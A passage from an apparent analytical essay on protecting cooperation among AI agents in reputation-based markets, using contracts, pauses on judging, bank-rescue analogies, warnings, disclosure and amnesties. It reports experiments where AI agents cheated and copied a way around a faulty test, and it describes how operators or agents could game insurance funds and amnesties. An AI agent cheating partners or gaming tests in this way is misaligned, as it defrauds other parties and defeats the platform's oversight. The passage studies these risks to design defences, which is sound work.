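In the experiments, the agents proposed the contracts or mediators themselves and voted on them. Contracts recovered about 80% of the possible gains and mediators 70%, while reputation recovered at most 32%. When Tewolde and colleagues let the more successful models become more common, the figures for contracts and mediators rose to nearly 100%. These results make contracts and mediators the best-tested way to protect cooperation among AI agents, but contracts require payments that someone can enforce, and a mediator concentrates power in one place. Weaker models also struggled with both, and GPT-4o achieved only 24%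 of the possible gains with mediators and 45% with contracts.

Neither mechanism rules out a collapse. If every agent expects the others to reject all contracts and defect, no agent gains by behaving differently. A market could reserve contracts for its most valuable deals, where cheating gains an agent the most, and rely on reputation for small favours.

### Pausing a decline

Suppose a faulty update to the judge raises the false-bad rate in the worked case from 10% to 40%. The share of agents in good standing falls from 87% to 58%, 43%, 32%, 24%, 17% and 11% over six rounds. That is below the 13% tipping point for the original error rate, so repairing the judge at that point doesn't reverse the collapse. If the platform instead stops recording new bad marks after two rounds, 43% of agents are still in good standing, and the population recovers after the repair.

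Agents act so quickly that the pause in judging has to start automatically. While it lasts, cheating carries no penalty. The platform can limit the damage by logging all actions and judging them once the judge works again, provided the agents know that their actions will be judged later.

Temporarily stopping agents from cutting ties could slow a run. In the panic model of da Gama Batista and colleagues, sudden losses of support do more damage than gradual ones, so a queue that let each agent lose only one partner at a time would help. The queue should not apply when there is proof that a partner cheated, because agents protect themselves by leaving defectors. Anand and colleagues suggest similar circuit breakers for markets with AI investors but did not test them. Agents that expect a pause might also rush to leave before it starts.

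### Borrowing from bank rescues

| Bank measure | Equivalent for AI agents | Who decides | Who pays | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of withdrawals | A short freeze on bad marks or cut ties | The platform, under rules set in advance | Agents that must keep bad partners for longer | Cheats that keep dealing during the freeze |
| Deposit insurance | A fund that compensates the victims of suspected agents | The fund's managers | The platform, its users or a government | Operators that stage frauds between their own agents |
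| Lender of last resort | Temporary reputation points for agents with good records of their own | A body that can audit those records quickly | Agents that trust a borrower and lose by it | Operators that keep thin margins because they expect a rescue |

Who can impose these measures depends on the kind of market. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. If one organisation governs all the agents, it can impose any of these measures. If several organisations share an environment, they have to agree on the rules, and should do so before a crisis. Open public infrastructure has no central authority, so there may be nobody who can order a freeze.

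A guarantee fund makes it safer to deal with a suspected agent. Suppose a partner gains 2 points from an honest deal and loses 3 to a fraud. The partner should deal only if the chance of fraud is below 40%. If the fund covers 80% of the loss, that limit rises to 77%. But an operator could have one of its agents defraud another and collect 2.4 points from the fund each time. The fund could prevent this by requiring suspected agents to put down a deposit that covers the claims against them.

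Under stern judging, helping a distrusted agent damages the helper's own reputation. A platform that insures agents against fraud by a distrusted agent would therefore also have to promise that they won't lose reputation for dealing with it.

Whether an insurance fund works may depend on who pays for it. Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, draw on their earlier finding that deposit insurance strengthens a banking system that has lost public confidence only if taxpayers subsidise it. The subsidy should grow as confidence in the regulator falls. If this carries over to AI agents, a fund that relies entirely on fees from the market's users might do little good.

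Emergency support for a small number of agents can prevent a much larger collapse. In the network with six ties per agent, when 120 agents fall at once, they push roughly another 120 below the cutoff, and the cascade then spreads to almost all 10,000. The platform could stop the cascade by lending the second group enough points to stay at the cutoff. Most would need only a few points, though an agent with a single partner would need 16. Lending only to agents that earned their other points through their own conduct would exclude some accomplices of the first group. The loans could expire as the agents earn new points.

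### Posting warnings early

In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. His smaller experiments show that a warning's effect depends heavily on when and where it is given.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| One cheat in view, no warning | 61 of 80 |
| One cheat in view, one warning | 12 of 80 |
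| One cheat in view, two warnings | 2 of 80 |
| Warning about a cheat with no label | 20% |
| Same warning about a cheat labelled as accepted | 82% |

A note that an honest agent placed above its own code had almost no effect on cheating, but a message in the team chat greatly reduced it. A platform should therefore send warnings where agents read messages, before its own systems approve the bad conduct.

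These warnings named a faulty test and repeated the rule against getting around it, without accusing a particular agent. The closest equivalent for reputation would be a warning such as "some recent bad marks are wrong, so check before refusing", but nobody has tested it. Warnings that name a suspect could start a run, and a group of slanderers could easily imitate them.

### The dispute over disclosure

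Morrison and White show how bad news about one bank can harm another that has no business with it. Depositors cannot inspect banks, so they rely on the regulator to keep unsound ones out. When the regulator closes a bank it had approved, depositors lose confidence in the regulator's judgement and may withdraw from every bank it supervises.

The same could happen to a registry that vets agents. Suppose users think there is a 70% chance that a registry is competent. One in ten of the agents that a competent registry admits is a cheat, compared with half of those that an incompetent one admits. Both kinds later catch half of the cheats they let in. After one public removal, the chance that this registry is competent falls to

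(0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 32%.

Honest agents that depend on the registry's approval would suffer too. Morrison and White conclude that a regulator can sometimes do more good by secretly keeping a weak bank open. They point to Northern Rock, a British bank whose depositors rushed to withdraw their money when the Bank of England announced emergency funding in 2007. Two larger banks, HBOS and RBS, received secret loans and had no such run. This comparison is weak evidence because the three banks differed in many other ways.

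In the model, secrecy lets the unsound bank keep wasting money, and depositors who expect cover-ups are less willing to use banks. The better policy depends on the regulator's reputation. A regulator with a poor reputation has to be open, because otherwise nobody will deposit anything. One with a middling reputation may do better with secrecy, and the choice makes no difference for one with a very strong reputation.

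This argument is less convincing for a marketplace of AI agents. It assumes that the regulator acts in the public interest, but a platform that earns fees from its agents has a selfish reason to hide their misconduct. Secrecy is also difficult where ratings are on a public blockchain. Admitting a fault helped in one of Vaid's experiments, where a note that the test was known to be faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% among GPT-4.1 agents, though only from 95% to 81% among GPT-5.6 Luna agents.

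A registry can also make openness less damaging by getting better at finding its own mistakes. In the example above, if competent registries caught all the cheats they had let in and incompetent ones caught only a fifth, a public removal would leave confidence at 70%.

The American response to the 2008 crisis suggests a compromise. The government took stakes in all the big banks, which avoided revealing which ones needed help, and the Federal Reserve later published the results of stress tests. A platform could likewise freeze bad marks for every agent on a suspect model, audit them all, and publish the findings on a date fixed in advance. If it has proof that an agent committed fraud, it should still tell that agent's current partners immediately, because a delay would leave them exposed. Giving the power to remove agents to a separate body would make cover-ups less likely, but Morrison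 and White note that British regulators with divided powers were criticised for reacting too slowly to Northern Rock's troubles.

In their model, banks under different regulators do not all lose credibility at once, which is another reason for variety. Agents approved by two independent registries would have similar protection.

### Restoring good reputations

Suppose all 10,000 agents under the worked rule have bad reputations and the false-bad rate is 10%. Reducing errors, even to zero, cannot revive cooperation by itself, because of the hysteresis described at the start. The platform could declare an amnesty that gives some agents a good reputation again. At the 10% error rate, a single amnesty must restore more than about 13% of the agents (1,274) to succeed. If the platform first cuts the error rate to 5%, restoring about 6% (558) is enough.

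Restoring only slightly more than the minimum makes recovery slow. The table shows how long the population takes to reach 80% in good standing.

| Share restored at once | With 10% false-bad errors | With 5% false-bad errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Collapses again | Collapses again |
| 10% | Collapses again | 23 rounds |
| 15% | 29 rounds | 14 rounds |
| 20% | 17 rounds | 10 rounds |

The platform can recover with fewer pardons if it controls who meets whom. It could put 1,000 agents in a closed group and pardon 200 of them. At the 10% error rate, that group would have about 870 good agents after 20 rounds. The platform could then add 2,000 more agents, let the larger group recover, and finally add the remaining 7,000. The share of good agents would stay above the tipping point throughout, and the whole population would pass 80% good agents in under 50 rounds without further pardons.

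Changing the rule helps even more. With the second chance described above, 50 restored agents could bring the whole population above 80% in seven rounds. A platform should therefore repair the judge and the rule before it pardons any agents.

Defectors could abuse an amnesty by continuing to withhold contributions, and they would be hard to detect until most of the population had regained good reputations. Under the example rule, a good agent keeps its reputation when it refuses to contribute to a group with a bad member. If 15% of agents have good reputations, an agent's two partners are both good in only about 2% of encounters. In the other 98%, a pardoned defector that never contributes looks the same as an agent following the rule.

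Persistent defectors also make recovery harder because they never regain good reputations. At a 10% error rate, if they make up a fifth of the population, the platform has to pardon honest agents amounting to about 18% of the population, restoring their good reputations, compared with 13% if there are no persistent defectors. If more than a third of the population are persistent defectors, good reputations disappear again no matter how many agents the platform pardons.

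Agents that expect an amnesty can be encouraged to cheat before it happens. In the donation game described earlier, refusing to help saves an agent 1 point, and the resulting bad mark loses it 1.5 points on average. Cheating becomes worthwhile if an amnesty has more than a one-in-three chance of erasing the mark before it does any harm. Operators could also register thousands of new names to have them pardoned.

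To reduce these risks, the platform could pardon only agents that had good records before the collapse and that pass a test. It could test each candidate by placing it in a group with two trusted agents that the platform runs itself. Under the rule in the worked example, a candidate that contributes regains its good standing unless the judge makes an error, and one that refuses keeps its bad standing. A patient cheat could pass this test and defect later, so the platform should limit the size of a pardoned agent's first few deals.

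Experiments by De Marzo and colleagues suggest that restarting the agents would not replace an amnesty. Their agents remembered no earlier rounds, but each could see what the others currently believed, so the populations kept an opinion after its cause had gone. Restarted agents could likewise adopt the old verdicts if they can still read them, so the platform would have to correct enough of the displayed verdicts at once.

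An amnesty also works only if agents still help partners in good standing. If operators have responded to the collapse by telling their agents to refuse everyone, good reputations will bring no help and will soon disappear again. In that case, the platform could start with a few contracts that make cooperation safe, and rely on reputation again once operators have changed their instructions.
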